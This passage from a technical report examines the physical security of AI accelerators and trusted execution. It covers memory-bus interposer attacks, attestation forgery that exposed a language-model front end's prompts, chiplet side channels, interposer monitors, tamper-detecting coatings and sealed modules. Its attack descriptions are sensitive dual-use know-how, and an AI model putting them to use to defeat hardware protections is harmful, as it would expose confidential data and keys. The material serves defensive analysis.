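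Vendors have responded to these attacks in much the same way each time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which appears to answer Battering RAM, places the attack outside the published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) does the same for TEE.fail, and SC Media reports that Intel won't issue mitigations for it either. In September 2026 AMD gave the same answer to a fault attack on DDR5 servers, evidently DDRop. TechRadar quotes AMD as saying that it "does not plan to assign a CVE" (an entry in the public register of security flaws) "or release mitigations".

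Existing processors would be hard to fix in any case. Intel has indicated that no update can change how their memory encryption works, according to Chuang and colleagues. Restoring freshness, meaning protection against replayed data, would also add a lot of overhead, because the processor would need a version number for every block of memory. There are too many of these to keep on the die, so most would have to go into memory too, with further numbers protecting them, and so on up to a single value on the die. If each number protects eight below it, 512 megabytes in 64-byte blocks needs eight levels and a terabyte needs 12. Those are roughly the size limits of Intel's older and newer designs, and the newer one dropped replay protection to reach the larger size.

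AMD treats a tapped memory bus as the customer's problem in one chip, but it designs against the threat in Versal Premium Gen 2, a family of configurable chips. ServeTheHome's *AMD Versal Premium Gen2 at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that AMD counts tapped memory wires among the dangers it plans for and offers encryption with rolling counters to block replays.

For an insider in a data centre, installation time may matter most, because the attack needs only one short visit to fit the DDRop tap and the rest runs in software. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, which the machine's owner always has but a rogue technician may not.

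### How a stolen processor key undermines a GPU

NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the host processor. This virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation and exchanges encrypted data with the GPU. The customer uses the host processor's attestation to verify that the virtual machine is protected. Anyone with a stolen processor key can forge that attestation.

Chuang and colleagues attacked dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. They presented a false processor attestation and a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer, which the checks accepted as coming from the attackers' own machine. Two applications then passed attestation while running without any protection. One hosted programming notebooks and the other was a front end for a language model, so a user could have typed confidential prompts that the machine's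 operator could read.

Nobody had to open a GPU or extract a key from it. Tying each GPU's attestation firmly to one host would prevent attackers from borrowing it, but probably wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker could attach a genuine GPU to a fake protected machine. The GPU would then exchange its encrypted data with software the attacker controls.

Some services responded by checking where a processor is. Users can require evidence that it is in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be held by trusted operators. That may be enough for a customer who trusts a large cloud company but fears an unknown operator. It doesn't help a regulator who wants to check on the cloud company, because that company controls the data centre.

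### Memory in the package

HBM has no socket into which an attacker could fit a tap. The memory stacks stand a few millimetres from the compute die, and the wires between them run through the silicon underneath. There are also far more of them. A DDR5 module has 64 data wires, not counting those for error correction, while the H100's memory has 5,120. At the 3 terabytes a second that the H100 moves to and from its memory, each wire carries

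3 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 5,120 wires ≈ 4.7 × 10⁹ bits per second.

To intercept the data, an attacker would have to connect to fine, buried wires carrying signals at that speed, without disturbing the signals or breaking the package. The cheap taps described above can't do this.

Stealing an HBM stack to read its data is no easier. An attacker can pull a DDR module out of its socket, cool it to slow the loss of data and read it in another machine, but an HBM stack is soldered to the silicon below it. Melting the solder would heat the DRAM and make it lose its contents faster. An attacker might cut or grind a cold stack free instead, but would then need to make thousands of new connections before the data faded.

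HBM is therefore a real physical barrier because it is hard to reach, even if its contents aren't encrypted. According to Chutes, a company that offers confidential GPU computing, Hopper GPUs such as the H100 decrypt incoming data as they copy it into a protected region of memory. Firewalls in the GPU stop other devices from reading that region. These firewalls only control requests that go through the chip, so they would not stop someone who had reached the memory wires. This description covers Hopper, and Blackwell and Rubin may work differently.

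The firewalls matter because a package has legitimate connections to outside devices. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA supports direct access to HBM by other companies' devices over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. They say confidential computing mode blocks this access. With the mode off, a device could read the memory without anyone touching the package.

Data also leaves the package whenever several accelerators share a job. Hopper GPUs exchange it over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between accelerators, and Chutes says this traffic is unencrypted. The wires run across a board that holds eight GPUs. Software on the host can't reach them, so an attacker would need to attach a tap to the board's traces, which Chutes says NVIDIA considers outside its threat model. Such a tap would be much harder to build than one for a memory socket, since these traces have no socket.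 But it could expose intermediate results and sometimes weights, because a large model is usually spread over many GPUs that pass this data between them.

Data can also leak through the plug-in memory modules on a Vera Rubin board. The published taps fit DDR4 and DDR5 server modules, so an attacker would probably have to design a new one for these. Still, software developers can choose what to store in the modules, and keeping secret weights in HBM would be a simple precaution when they fit there.

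Some versions of AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2 combine in-package memory with encryption. AMD says putting the memory in the package shrinks the attack surface, and that the memory's contents are always encrypted. AMD chose LPDDR5X for this memory instead of HBM. On an H100, encrypting all HBM traffic could take up 11 per cent of the chip's arithmetic, according to the estimate in the first section.

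### Links between dies

AMD's largest FPGAs join several dies side by side in one package, and AMD treated the wires between them like wires within a single die. In July 2025, AMD warned in its *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* that an attacker who takes such a package apart and reaches the microbumps can read back the device's unencrypted configuration through the connections between the dies. The compute dies in a B200 also exchange data over wires hidden inside the package, so a designer may be tempted to treat those wires the same way.

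The devices treat those connections as an internal interface. That is reasonable while the package is intact, but taking it apart exposes the connections, and an attacker who could not read the encrypted configuration file can then read its decrypted contents. AMD believes its recommended mitigation protects against this. The advisory covers three FPGA families and doesn't show that an accelerator would expose its secrets in the same way. But the B200 also consists of dies that communicate across microbumps, so its designers also have to decide which requests one die should accept from another.

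Shortening a link also doesn't stop an attacker who controls its traffic through software. AMD's server processors route data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. An attack called Fabricked exploited how this network sets up memory routing at startup, and gave a malicious cloud host full access to protected virtual machines. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time and needed no physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack that diverts the security processor's memory traffic to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but the memory protections remain uninitialised. The attacker can then read protected memory or forge attestations without opening the server.

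One defence against physical access is to encrypt the data that passes between dies. The dies first identify each other and agree on a key. The sender then encrypts each block of data, numbers it and adds a short code that only a holder of the key can compute. The receiver rejects any block with a wrong code or an old number, which prevents the kind of replay that DDRop relies on. This is simpler than protecting a large memory, which needs a tree of counters, because each end of the link can store the last number in a single counter.

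The obstacle is speed. The B200's compute dies exchange 10 terabytes a second. At the 75 operations per byte that Petrie and Aarne assume for encryption with an authenticity check, this comes to

10 × 10¹² bytes × 75 operations = 7.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

That is more than a third of the H100's arithmetic capacity, so a designer would need dedicated circuits, which add area, power and delay. Encrypting only keys, firmware and commands to the security circuits would reduce this overhead. An attacker on the link could then see working data but couldn't steal a key or impersonate the root of trust. Encryption would also protect the circuits that drive these links, which researchers have found comparatively easy to probe with a laser.

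### Spying from a neighbouring chiplet

Putting dies closer together could create a new risk. In *Spying Across Chiplets*, Di Natale, Rabache and colleagues (2026) asked whether one chiplet could pick up another's secrets without a wire between them. They considered a chiplet with an antenna or similar part for communication, which a dishonest supplier or malicious firmware could turn into a listening device. Such parts are plausible, since other researchers have proposed wireless links between the chiplets of AI accelerators.

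The team began by simulating a small circuit that combines an 8-bit input x with an 8-bit key k and passes the result through a substitution step from AES. They recorded the supply current for all 256 inputs. For each possible key, they predicted the number of 1s in the output:

L(x, k) = number of 1s in S(x ⊕ k)

S is the substitution step, and ⊕ means the circuit compares the two numbers bit by bit and outputs a 1 wherever they differ. The prediction for the correct key was clearly the closest match to the current.

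The researchers then simulated the electromagnetic coupling between the victim's power line and a second chiplet facing it across a 20-micrometre air gap. One receiver was a metal plate 50 micrometres square. It picked up mainly changes in the current, so the attack didn't easily work on the raw signal. Taking a running sum of the samples roughly restored the original waveform, and the correct key stood out again. The other receiver was a metal line a millimetre long. Its signal was more complicated and revealed the key only at the very end, when the output of the substitution step switched.

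These results come from simulation. The team simplified the materials and power wiring, left out the capacitors that smooth a real chip's power supply, and chose the receiver's electrical load arbitrarily. They conclude only that some leakage from the power line is possible, and they advise caution about its strength. The victim was a tiny circuit with one byte of key and nothing else running. In an accelerator, billions of other transistors would be switching, and the compute dies lie side by side instead of face to face.

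The evidence for leakage through a shared power supply is stronger. Di Natale and colleagues cite earlier work in which one region of an FPGA picked up the activity of another, and one chip on a board picked up the activity of a neighbour. In a package from a single trusted maker, an attacker would first need to control a suitable circuit. The risk grows if makers start to buy chiplets from many suppliers.

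### A root of trust in the interposer

A designer could put the security circuits in the layer that connects the chiplets, rather than trusting every chiplet. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for packages with an active interposer, which contains transistors as well as wires. Every message between chiplets has to cross the interposer. Because it doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, a government or company could have the interposer made on an older process, such as 65 nanometres, in a factory they trust.

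Monitors in the interposer check each request to read or write memory and block any that no rule allows. Each rule sets which chiplet may use which range of addresses and whether it may read, write or both. A further check on the data itself can stop a particular value, such as a key, from reaching shared memory. Because the interposer labels the messages, one chiplet can't impersonate another.

Processors with many cores also keep local copies of shared data and exchange messages to keep the copies consistent. A malicious chiplet can abuse these messages to get around ordinary memory permissions, so the design checks them too. These checks reduced performance by about 4 per cent on average in a 64-core system. All active circuits, including the security circuits, fill only 2.68 per cent of the interposer.

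Keeping transistors to a small share of the interposer's area limits cost, because fewer interposers are lost to defects. *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2016) reproduces calculations of how many interposers would survive manufacturing at 2,000 defects per square metre. The figure is 94.1 per cent with wires alone, 93.9 per cent with transistors on 1 per cent of the area, and 61.5 per cent with transistors everywhere.

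Williams and colleagues' design defends against a malicious chiplet, not against a person with a probe. Someone who takes the package apart could bypass the monitors or read the wires behind them. The design also needs an interposer that carries all the traffic. The B200's silicon bridges are separate pieces, so its maker would have to put monitors into each bridge or change the package.

*InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) comes closer to detecting physical interference. It proposes using the wiring of an active interposer as a PUF. A signal travels along two routes of nominally equal length, and a small circuit records on which route it arrives first. Tiny manufacturing differences determine the result, and many such comparisons produce a 256-bit fingerprint of the interposer. If someone reroutes a wire or inserts a circuit into it, the extra delay should make that route stand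 out from the others.

In simulations, fingerprints from different interposers differed in about 46 per cent of their bits, close to the ideal 50. Repeated readings of the same interposer agreed in 98 per cent of bits, which would leave about five wrong bits in 256, so the design repeats its measurements and discards unstable ones. The added circuits took up under 0.23 per cent of the area. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a real interposer under attack. A good probe barely disturbs the wire it touches, so its effect on the delay might be too small to distinguish from normal changes caused by temperature and ageing. The design also needs an interposer with reconfigurable wiring, and these are still mostly a research subject.

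### One die, or several in a stack

All of these links disappear if the security circuits are on the same die as the processor they control. A separate security chip has to send its decisions over a wire. If the accelerator runs only with that chip's permission, an attacker can try to replace the chip with one that always grants it. On a shared die, the permission signal never leaves the silicon, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to be much harder to modify.

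They also see a supply-chain advantage in building the security circuits into the processor's die. A factory prints a die's circuits through a set of masks, which work like stencils. If the security circuits are on the same masks as the rest of the processor, every working die includes them. Someone could divert accelerators before a separate security component is attached.

Firmware on the accelerator's existing processors also runs inside the chip, so it offers some of the same benefit without new silicon. But it is only as secure as the chip's hardware protections, including any defences against voltage faults.

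A shared die is harder to trust because an outside auditor can examine a small, separate security chip much more easily than security circuits spread through a proprietary processor with billions of transistors. Spreading the circuits out makes them harder for an attacker to disable, but also harder to check for backdoors. Petrie and Aarne suggest confining them to a dedicated block with a published design. This would help an auditor find the right part of the die, though it would also help an attacker. The published block still seems preferable, since an attacker with a capable laboratory would probably find the circuits anyway, and an auditor can't certify a design that is kept secret.

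The other objection is time. Only the accelerator's maker can change the die, and nobody can add circuits to chips already in use. As a rough estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading designs. Older accelerators would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years:

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at the earliest, 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at the latest.

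A maker that began in October 2026 would therefore finish the transition between mid-2030 and late 2034, or later if growth in computing power slowed. Petrie and Aarne hoped for protection at scale by 2027, so they also consider parts that can be added to existing accelerators.

A shared die also leaves the back of the chip exposed. The two optical attacks on AMD's 7-Series chips used a laser to read signals on internal wires, because integration had put those signals out of reach of easier methods such as a memory-bus tap. Petrie and Aarne think an accelerator may still need a larger enclosure to keep tools away from the chip's surface, even with the security circuits on the main die.

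A single die also can't hold everything. A B200 package has 192 gigabytes of HBM because its compute dies have room for only a tiny fraction of that memory. A designer can keep keys and security checks on the die, but the weights of a large model have to be stored on other dies.

Stacking dies might protect them better than placing them side by side. Gu and colleagues argue that nobody can remove a layer from a bonded stack without damaging the chip's normal function. The upper layers also hide the lower ones from light and blur the heat patterns that an infrared camera could read. The team proposes adding circuits that generate random heat to conceal the rest of the chip's activity, though the extra heat would be a drawback on an accelerator that already produces 1,200 watts. They base their argument on the structure of such stacks and don't report an attack on one.

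Another design that Gu and colleagues describe stacks a die of security circuits on top of an ordinary processor, which sends its critical signals to the upper die for encryption or monitoring. The lower die can also work alone, so the maker can sell the same processor with or without protection. This is a weakness if the chip's use must be restricted, because an attacker who managed to separate the dies would have a working, unrestricted processor, unless the maker had made the lower die dependent on the upper one.

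Every stack also has an outermost die with an exposed face, and any security circuits in that die are closest to the attacker's microscope. AMD plans to use this position for defense in its Versal TR chips, where a protection die will cover the backside of the main die and contain sensors to detect an attack.

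## Can the package itself block or detect an attack?

A second active die is the most elaborate cover for the back of a chip. Simpler covers include a film of metal or resin and a fine wire that triggers an alarm when it breaks. Another method checks electrically whether the cooler is still in place, without adding a cover. A cover's value depends largely on how removing it affects the chip.

### Coatings and metal films

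An opaque layer on the chip's backside stops optical probing until an attacker removes it. Metal works well because it conducts heat and blocks nearly all infrared light, even as a film a tenth of a micrometre thick. Hard resin also obstructs needles and makes the package hard to open without breaking the die. AMD's advice for its 7-Series chips also mentions conformal coatings, thin protective films that follow the shape of the parts on a circuit board.

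A layer that looks opaque may still let infrared light through, as bare silicon does. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, FIPS 140-3, the US standard for modules that handle cryptographic keys, requires tamper-evident material used to hide a module's contents to be opaque or translucent in the visible spectrum. Bare silicon would pass that test, so a buyer worried about optical probing should ask how much infrared light a coating blocks.

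The bigger weakness is that a passive layer has no connection to the circuits it covers. Mosavirik and Tajik (2024), in *BackMon*, point out that an attacker can remove an opaque layer, or one with laser-engraved marks that distort the light, and the chip will run exactly as before. Vashistha and colleagues concluded more broadly that attackers can get around many optical countermeasures and that none works against every type of optical attack.

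A passive coating slows the attacker, and careless removal may destroy the chip. Removal can also leave evidence for an inspector, unless the attacker can apply a convincing new coating. But a passive coating offers little protection against a laboratory that has several chips to practise on and needs only one key.

### Covers that the chip can check

A chip could erase its keys when someone removes a cover, but it needs a way to check that the cover is there. That is difficult on the backside, which has no wiring. One solution uses the small amount of infrared light that certain structures in a chip emit when current flows through them. A reflective layer on the backside sends some of this light back through the silicon, where light-sensitive structures can measure it. If someone removes the layer, the reflection changes.

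Mosavirik and Tajik list two designs of this type, a coating from 2018 and a protection wafer from 2022. Both need extra manufacturing steps. They also check the cover only where there are emitters and sensors, so a small hole elsewhere might go unnoticed.

Another option is an alarm wire. TechRadar describes a backside shield that the French research institute CEA-Leti unveiled in 2017, with a winding metal wire between layers of polymer. It works like the zigzag sensor line on the front of a smartcard chip. A circuit sends a signal through the wire and checks that it arrives unchanged. A break or short circuit sets off the alarm, which typically makes the chip erase its data. A wire on the backside also needs electrical connections to the front, either through the silicon or around its edge.

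The spacing of the wire determines the size of hole an attacker can make without touching it. An optical attack needs a larger hole than a needle does, because the light enters the silicon as a cone and narrows to a point at the transistors. The width of the cone at the surface is

width = 2 × thickness of the silicon × tan θ

where θ is the angle between the edge of the cone and its centre line. A good microscope lens in air gives an angle of about 14 degrees inside silicon. With 100 micrometres of silicon above the transistors, the opening would have to be about 50 micrometres wide. A narrower one would cut off part of the light and blur the spot. Grinding the silicon down to 10 micrometres would reduce the opening to 5 micrometres, but the attacker would have to get past the wire first.

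A finer wire protects better, but an attacker with an ion beam might bridge the wire before cutting it, so that the signal still arrives. The circuit that checks the wire needs power, so a chip that is switched off and has no battery can only check the wire at the next start. By then, the attacker may have repaired the wire.

Such shields are rare because they are expensive. Mosavirik and Tajik consider defences that detect backside tampering very effective, but very expensive and highly customised. They wrote in 2024 that no countermeasure against these attacks was commercially available.

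### Coatings that generate a key

An alarm is useful only if the chip erases its keys before the attacker can stop the erasure. A coating PUF (physical unclonable function) has no stored key to erase. In 2006, Pim Tuyls and colleagues at Philips described a design in which they covered the wired side of a chip with a coating containing randomly distributed particles and derived a key from the coating's electrical properties.

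The chip measures the coating with many small sensors in its top wiring layer. Each sensor consists of two interlocking metal combs that form a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Its capacitance C depends on the shape of the combs and on the material around them:

C = ε₀ × ε × g

Here ε₀ is a physical constant, g describes the shape of the combs, and ε is the permittivity of the coating, which measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. All sensors have nearly the same shape, but the particles are arranged differently over each one, so ε and C vary from sensor to sensor.

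To measure the capacitance C, the chip can connect the sensor to an oscillator that slows down as C rises, and count the oscillations in a fixed time. Heat and supply voltage also affect the oscillator's speed, but the chip can remove much of this error by comparing the count with that of a reference capacitor that the coating doesn't affect.

The chip then converts each measurement into bits. If the possible values are divided into eight equally likely bands, each measurement gives three bits, so a 128-bit key would need at least 43 sensors. In practice it would need more, because repeated measurements of the same sensor never agree perfectly and the chip has to correct the errors.

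A toy example shows how the correction works. When the chip is made, three bits of the measurement are 1, 0 and 1. The chip picks a random secret bit, say 1, and writes it three times:

101 ⊕ 111 = 010

As before, ⊕ marks a bit-by-bit comparison. The chip stores the result, 010, which engineers call helper data, and discards everything else. Later it measures the coating again, and this time the third bit comes out wrong:

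100 ⊕ 010 = 110

Two of the three bits are 1, so the chip decodes the secret bit as 1. Real designs use more efficient codes and repeat the process for many secret bits. The chip then uses a hash function to turn these bits into a fixed-length key, which it deletes after use.

The helper data can be stored in ordinary memory. Someone who reads 010 learns only that the original measurement was either 101 or 010, so they can't tell whether the secret bit was 1 or 0, provided the coating is random enough to make both equally likely.

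An attacker who drills through the coating changes the permittivity around the hole. If that alters more bits than the code can correct, the chip computes a wrong secret and the hash turns it into an unrelated key, so data encrypted with the original key stays unreadable. The protection needs no battery or alarm circuit, so it also works while the chip is switched off. Tuyls and colleagues reported that an invasive attack on a coated chip revealed only a small part of the key.

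The error correction has to be strong enough to handle errors caused by temperature changes and years of ageing. But the more errors it tolerates, the more damage an attacker can do without losing the key. Small, closely spaced sensors help because even a narrow hole then takes up much of one sensor's area.

The main difficulty on an accelerator is where to put the coating. Philips put it on the wired face, which was the exposed side of many chips at the time. In a flip-chip package, the exposed side is the backside, which has no wiring layer to hold the combs. A designer could add a second die with sensors there, or put the random material into an enclosure around the whole package.

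The coating, like any PUF, also can't protect a key while the chip is using it. Vashistha and colleagues note that PUFs reveal invasive tampering but are vulnerable to laser faults and to cameras that record the light from switching transistors. Those attacks could come through the uncoated side.

### Sensing a missing cooler through the power supply

Attackers normally have to remove a working accelerator's cooler before they can attack the chip from the back. Mosavirik and Tajik tested whether a chip can detect the cooler's removal by measuring its own power supply, without an added cover or an external sensor.

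When a circuit suddenly draws more current, the voltage it receives drops slightly. The ratio between the two changes is the impedance of the supply:

|Z| ≈ ΔV ÷ ΔI

Here ΔV is the change in voltage and ΔI is the change in current. The impedance depends on how fast the current varies. The voltage regulator and the large capacitors on the circuit board matter most for slow changes, while the wiring and transistors on the die matter most for very fast ones. The package has its main influence at speeds in between.

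The impedance also has peaks at certain frequencies. One important peak comes from the inductance of the package, L, which opposes changes in current, and the capacitance of the die, C, which stores charge. It lies at

f = 1 ÷ (2π × √(L × C))

For example, an inductance of 100 picohenries and a capacitance of 100 nanofarads would put the peak at about 50 megahertz. A small change in either moves the peak, and a change in resistance alters its height.

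The cooler is usually not connected to the chip's power supply, but Mosavirik and Tajik give two main reasons why it still has an effect. First, the chip gets hotter without its cooler, and heat changes the resistance of metal and the properties of the insulation between layers. Second, the cooler affects the electromagnetic field around the power wiring. Power reaches the chip through pairs of wide metal sheets inside the circuit boards, and the gap between two sheets resonates at some frequencies, a little like the air in an organ pipe. The resulting field extends beyond the edges of the sheets, so a large piece of metal nearby affects it.

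The experiment used a Kria KV260, a development kit with an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip made on a 16-nanometre process. The team configured part of the chip's programmable logic as a measuring instrument. One group of circuits wasted power at a chosen frequency, which made the supply voltage fluctuate. Other circuits, called ring oscillators, run more slowly at lower voltage, so the team used them to measure the fluctuation. The instrument tested 157 frequencies between 100 hertz and 1 gigahertz in seconds.

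The team took the cooling apart in stages. They switched off the fan, removed it, removed the metal fins and finally removed the heat spreader, which exposed the silicon. At each stage they repeated the measurement 110 times, and they carried out the series in a thermal chamber at −5, 5, 25 and 45 °C. For each frequency they then calculated the difference of means:

D(f) = |average Z of the untouched system − average Z after tampering|

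The researchers also measured the untouched system on two different days to find out how much the readings vary without tampering. At 25 °C, the two days' averages never differed by more than 2.12 thousandths of an ohm, so a larger difference could count as a sign of tampering.

Every stage was detectable at all four temperatures, in distinct frequency ranges between 100 kilohertz and 10 megahertz. Even switching off the fan was detectable. Removing the heat spreader had a larger effect at −5 °C than at 45 °C, so the margin for detection is smaller in warm surroundings.

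The result is promising but appears to come from a single board. Two sets of measurements on an untouched system are too few to estimate the method's false alarm rate over years of use. The strongest changes occurred in three frequency regions that the team links to the connections between the system's circuit boards, so a different system would have a different pattern.

Heat makes the result harder to interpret. The team attributes much of the change to the chip getting hotter, but a chip also gets hotter when its workload increases. Mosavirik and Tajik maintain that impedance stays almost constant under different workloads, which would make it a better indicator than temperature. But their experiments varied the chamber's temperature, not the workload. An accelerator's power draw can rise from near idle to more than a kilowatt, so the effect of workload on impedance would be one of the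 first things to test.

A broken fan might also look like an attack. If the chip erased its keys in response, an ordinary cooling failure could disable it. A designer could instead make the chip pause and send an inspection request, but that would give a real attacker more time.

An attacker could also remove the cooler while the chip is off and put it back before switching it on. Mosavirik and Tajik think this would be hard to hide, because the glue would never spread in exactly the same way and the attacker wouldn't know the reference measurement stored in the chip. An honest technician who replaces the cooler would presumably change the measurement too, so someone trusted would have to record a new reference after each repair.

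The method is cheap because it needs no extra manufacturing step and can run on FPGAs already in use. But an accelerator has no programmable logic to spare, so its maker would have to design the measuring circuits into the die. Like other electronic sensors, these circuits don't work while the chip is off.

### AMD's protection die

AMD's Versal TR ("tamper-resistant"), announced on 12 November 2026, is an attempt to sell backside protection as a standard product. According to AMD's press release, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, AMD bonds a protection die over the entire backside of the main die, and the chip won't start if someone has tampered with the protection die or removed it. AMD calls the bonding method "3D active-on-active", meaning that both dies contain working circuits.

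AMD's product page also lists a sensor array across the full die and "cryptographic binding" between the two dies, according to TechRadar. AMD hasn't explained the binding, but TechRadar infers that it pairs each protection die with its own compute die so that an attacker couldn't substitute another one. IlSoftware.it's *Chip AMD più sicuri* notes that AMD doesn't publicly describe how the chip verifies the pairing.

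One plausible method is challenge and response. The compute die would send a random number to the protection die, which would combine it with a secret key and return the result. Only the original protection die would have the right key, and a recorded response would be useless because the next number would be different. An attacker might still try to detach the protection die and reconnect it beside the chip so that it keeps responding. To prevent this, the sensors would have to detect the separation, or the dies would need too many fine connections for anyone to rebuild.

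The chip won't start if an attacker strips off the protection die, which fixes the main weakness of passive covers and makes it much harder to observe a key in use. But the press release doesn't mention erasing keys. If a key remains in fuses or other permanent storage, an attacker may be able to read it even if the chip doesn't run. It is also unclear what the chip does when it detects an attack while running.

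Attackers could also target the startup check with voltage faults. AMD has improved the existing detector for voltage disturbances and added a second, independent type. Together they cover disturbances that hit two supply lines at once. They will have to act faster than the 7-Series voltage monitor did in the Chypnosis attack.

The other additions protect keys and firmware. The chips can check firmware with two types of digital signature designed to withstand quantum computers, and can combine several signature methods at startup. They also have a sensor for ageing in memory elements, which AMD lists among its safeguards for keys. AMD gives no details, but the sensor may be meant to guard against data leaks from memory cells that hold the same bit for years, since they can age in a way that leaves a trace of that bit.

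TechRadar reports that AMD says in a footnote that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified methods of attack. The product documentation describes the threat model and the limitations, but the product page has no public link to it. AMD also claims, based on its own analysis of competing products, that Versal TR is the first FPGA-based product with built-in protection against backside attacks.

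No independent laboratory has tested the chips, because none are available yet. AMD expects to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028. Sugue (2026) reports in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that organisations often protect such hardware with their own combinations of enclosures, special chips and other measures on the circuit board. If the protection die works as described, it could replace some of that custom engineering.

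Versal TR chips contain what AMD calls AI Engines, but they are not data-centre accelerators. AMD gives their maximum speed as 369 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Compared with the H100 figure used earlier, that is

369 × 10¹² ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19

or less than a fifth. In a 2024 presentation, AMD (2024) described the standard version of these chips as intended for vision and automotive use. Customers for the TR version include defence contractors, operators of critical infrastructure and financial technology companies. An accelerator producing 1,200 watts would have to send its heat through the extra die, which is a much harder problem than in a small embedded chip.

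The protection die also doesn't secure data outside the package. The standard chips use external DDR5 or LPDDR5X memory, and AMD's presentation lists built-in AES-XTS encryption for it. AES-XTS is deterministic, the property that TEE.fail exploited. A customer who relies on this encryption would still have to consider a memory-bus tap, even with a perfect shield over the silicon.

Each TR chip has a standard counterpart that fits the same position on a circuit board. Customers can start developing on the standard chip and switch later without redoing the circuit layout. This compatibility could be a weakness when the chip is supposed to restrict its owner, who might replace it with the unprotected version. To prevent this, the rest of the system or a remote inspector would need to verify cryptographically that the protected chip is still there.

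### Backside power wiring as an accidental shield

Backside power delivery, which puts the power wiring on the opposite side of the chip from the signal wiring, may protect future accelerators even without an added shield. Intel's 18A process uses it, and TSMC has announced it for its A16 process. Blackwell and Rubin use older processes that keep all the wiring on one side.

The chip maker first builds the transistors and the signal wiring on top of them, then bonds the wafer face down to a blank supporting wafer. It grinds away almost all the original silicon, builds the power wiring in its place and adds the solder bumps on that side. In the finished package, the power wiring therefore faces down towards the substrate, and the signal wiring faces up towards the cooler, beneath the supporting wafer's silicon.

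An attacker who removes the cooler can still see through that silicon, but then meets many layers of signal wiring, as on an old smartcard chip viewed from the front. The wires have gaps between them, and a single layer of fine parallel lines lets through some of the light that vibrates across them. However, chip makers usually run neighbouring layers at right angles, so the second layer blocks much of what passes the first. The attacker can't simply strip off this metal like a coating, because the chip needs it to work.

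The new arrangement might be worse at resisting needles and ion beams. The signal wires now lie above the transistors and the solder joints below still supply power, so an attacker no longer has to cut in between the transistors or detach the die. An attacker who removed the supporting silicon could reach the upper wires, and the chip might still run if they could keep it cool. The most sensitive signals may be on lower layers, though, where they are harder to reach.

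Chip makers could undo some of the protection if they leave gaps in the wiring to help them find faults, since an attacker could look through the same gaps. Keeping the gaps well away from the root of trust would preserve most of the protection for keys.

The wiring does not detect or respond to an attack by itself. But because the signal side now faces the attacker, a designer could run an alarm wire through its top layer, as smartcard makers do, without bonding anything to the chip. The alarm wire would take up some wiring space over the circuits worth protecting, which for a root of trust are a tiny part of the die.

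## How does a sealed module detect an intrusion, and what does it do then?

A shield over one die leaves the rest of the circuit board exposed, including the memory and the wires between chips. A sealed module puts all of them inside one enclosure fitted with an alarm. Obermaier and Immler (2018) explain in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that chips take a long time to develop and cost a lot, so not every chip on a board has strong protection of its own. An enclosure can also protect the chips that lack it.

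### The modules banks use

Banks have the longest commercial experience with such enclosures. In the 1970s the engineer Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a sealed black box for managing cash-machine PINs. Early boxes relied on lid switches, which attackers could avoid by cutting through the casing, so makers added photocells and tilt switches. By about 2000, makers of the better products kept parts that need servicing, such as batteries, apart from the core and potted the core in a solid block of hard, opaque resin.

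Potting alone does not reliably keep attackers out. According to *Tamper Resistance*, a patient attacker with a knife can scrape through the sticky resin to a chip and attach a probe, even though the scraping is supposed to break the components underneath.

IBM's µABYSS system of the mid-1980s used a sensor made of fine nichrome wire, wound around the device and embedded in resin. A circuit erased the keys if the wire broke. An attacker could slowly sandblast the resin away without breaking the wire, then bridge it. In 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov used acid etching and masking to expose a battery-powered chip in a Vasco Digipass 270, which showed that a good laboratory can attack live circuits behind wires in epoxy.

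The next products made it harder to remove the outer material without damaging the sensing layer beneath. The IBM 4753, launched in 1991, had a membrane printed with conductive ink under a tougher material of similar chemistry. Its successor, the 4758, had four overlapping zigzag conductors in a urethane sheet, potted in a chemically similar substance. An attacker cutting in had trouble even finding the conductors, and a solvent that removed the potting would presumably damage the sheet too.

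Inside the sensor sheet was a solid aluminium shield that kept electromagnetic signals in, and a filter kept the chip's working frequencies off the power line. If the shield had been outside the sensor, an attacker could have cut a slot in the metal to act as an antenna without setting off the alarm. *Tamper Resistance* reports that its author and his students tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found an attack on its hardware. A later model, the 4765, changed little apart from some bug fixes.

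These modules keep their keys in static RAM, which normally needs power to hold its contents. A battery supplies that power when the machine is off. Cutting the power does not reliably erase the keys, because static RAM can hold its contents without power for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could chill a module, cut through the sensor and move the memory to another circuit before the keys faded.

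Keys can also leave a permanent imprint in the memory that stores them. In one module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90 per cent of the bits that had stored them returned to their old values at power-up, which was enough to recover the keys. A careful design therefore overwrites keys instead of just cutting the power, and moves long-lived keys around in memory so that no cell holds the same bit for years.

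### What FIPS 140-3 asks for

The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest level of the US standard FIPS 140. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. For modules with several chips, the main physical differences between the top two levels are these:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | Hard potting or a strong case | An envelope that senses penetration from any direction |
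| When the module must erase its secrets | When someone opens a cover or door | When anything breaches the envelope |
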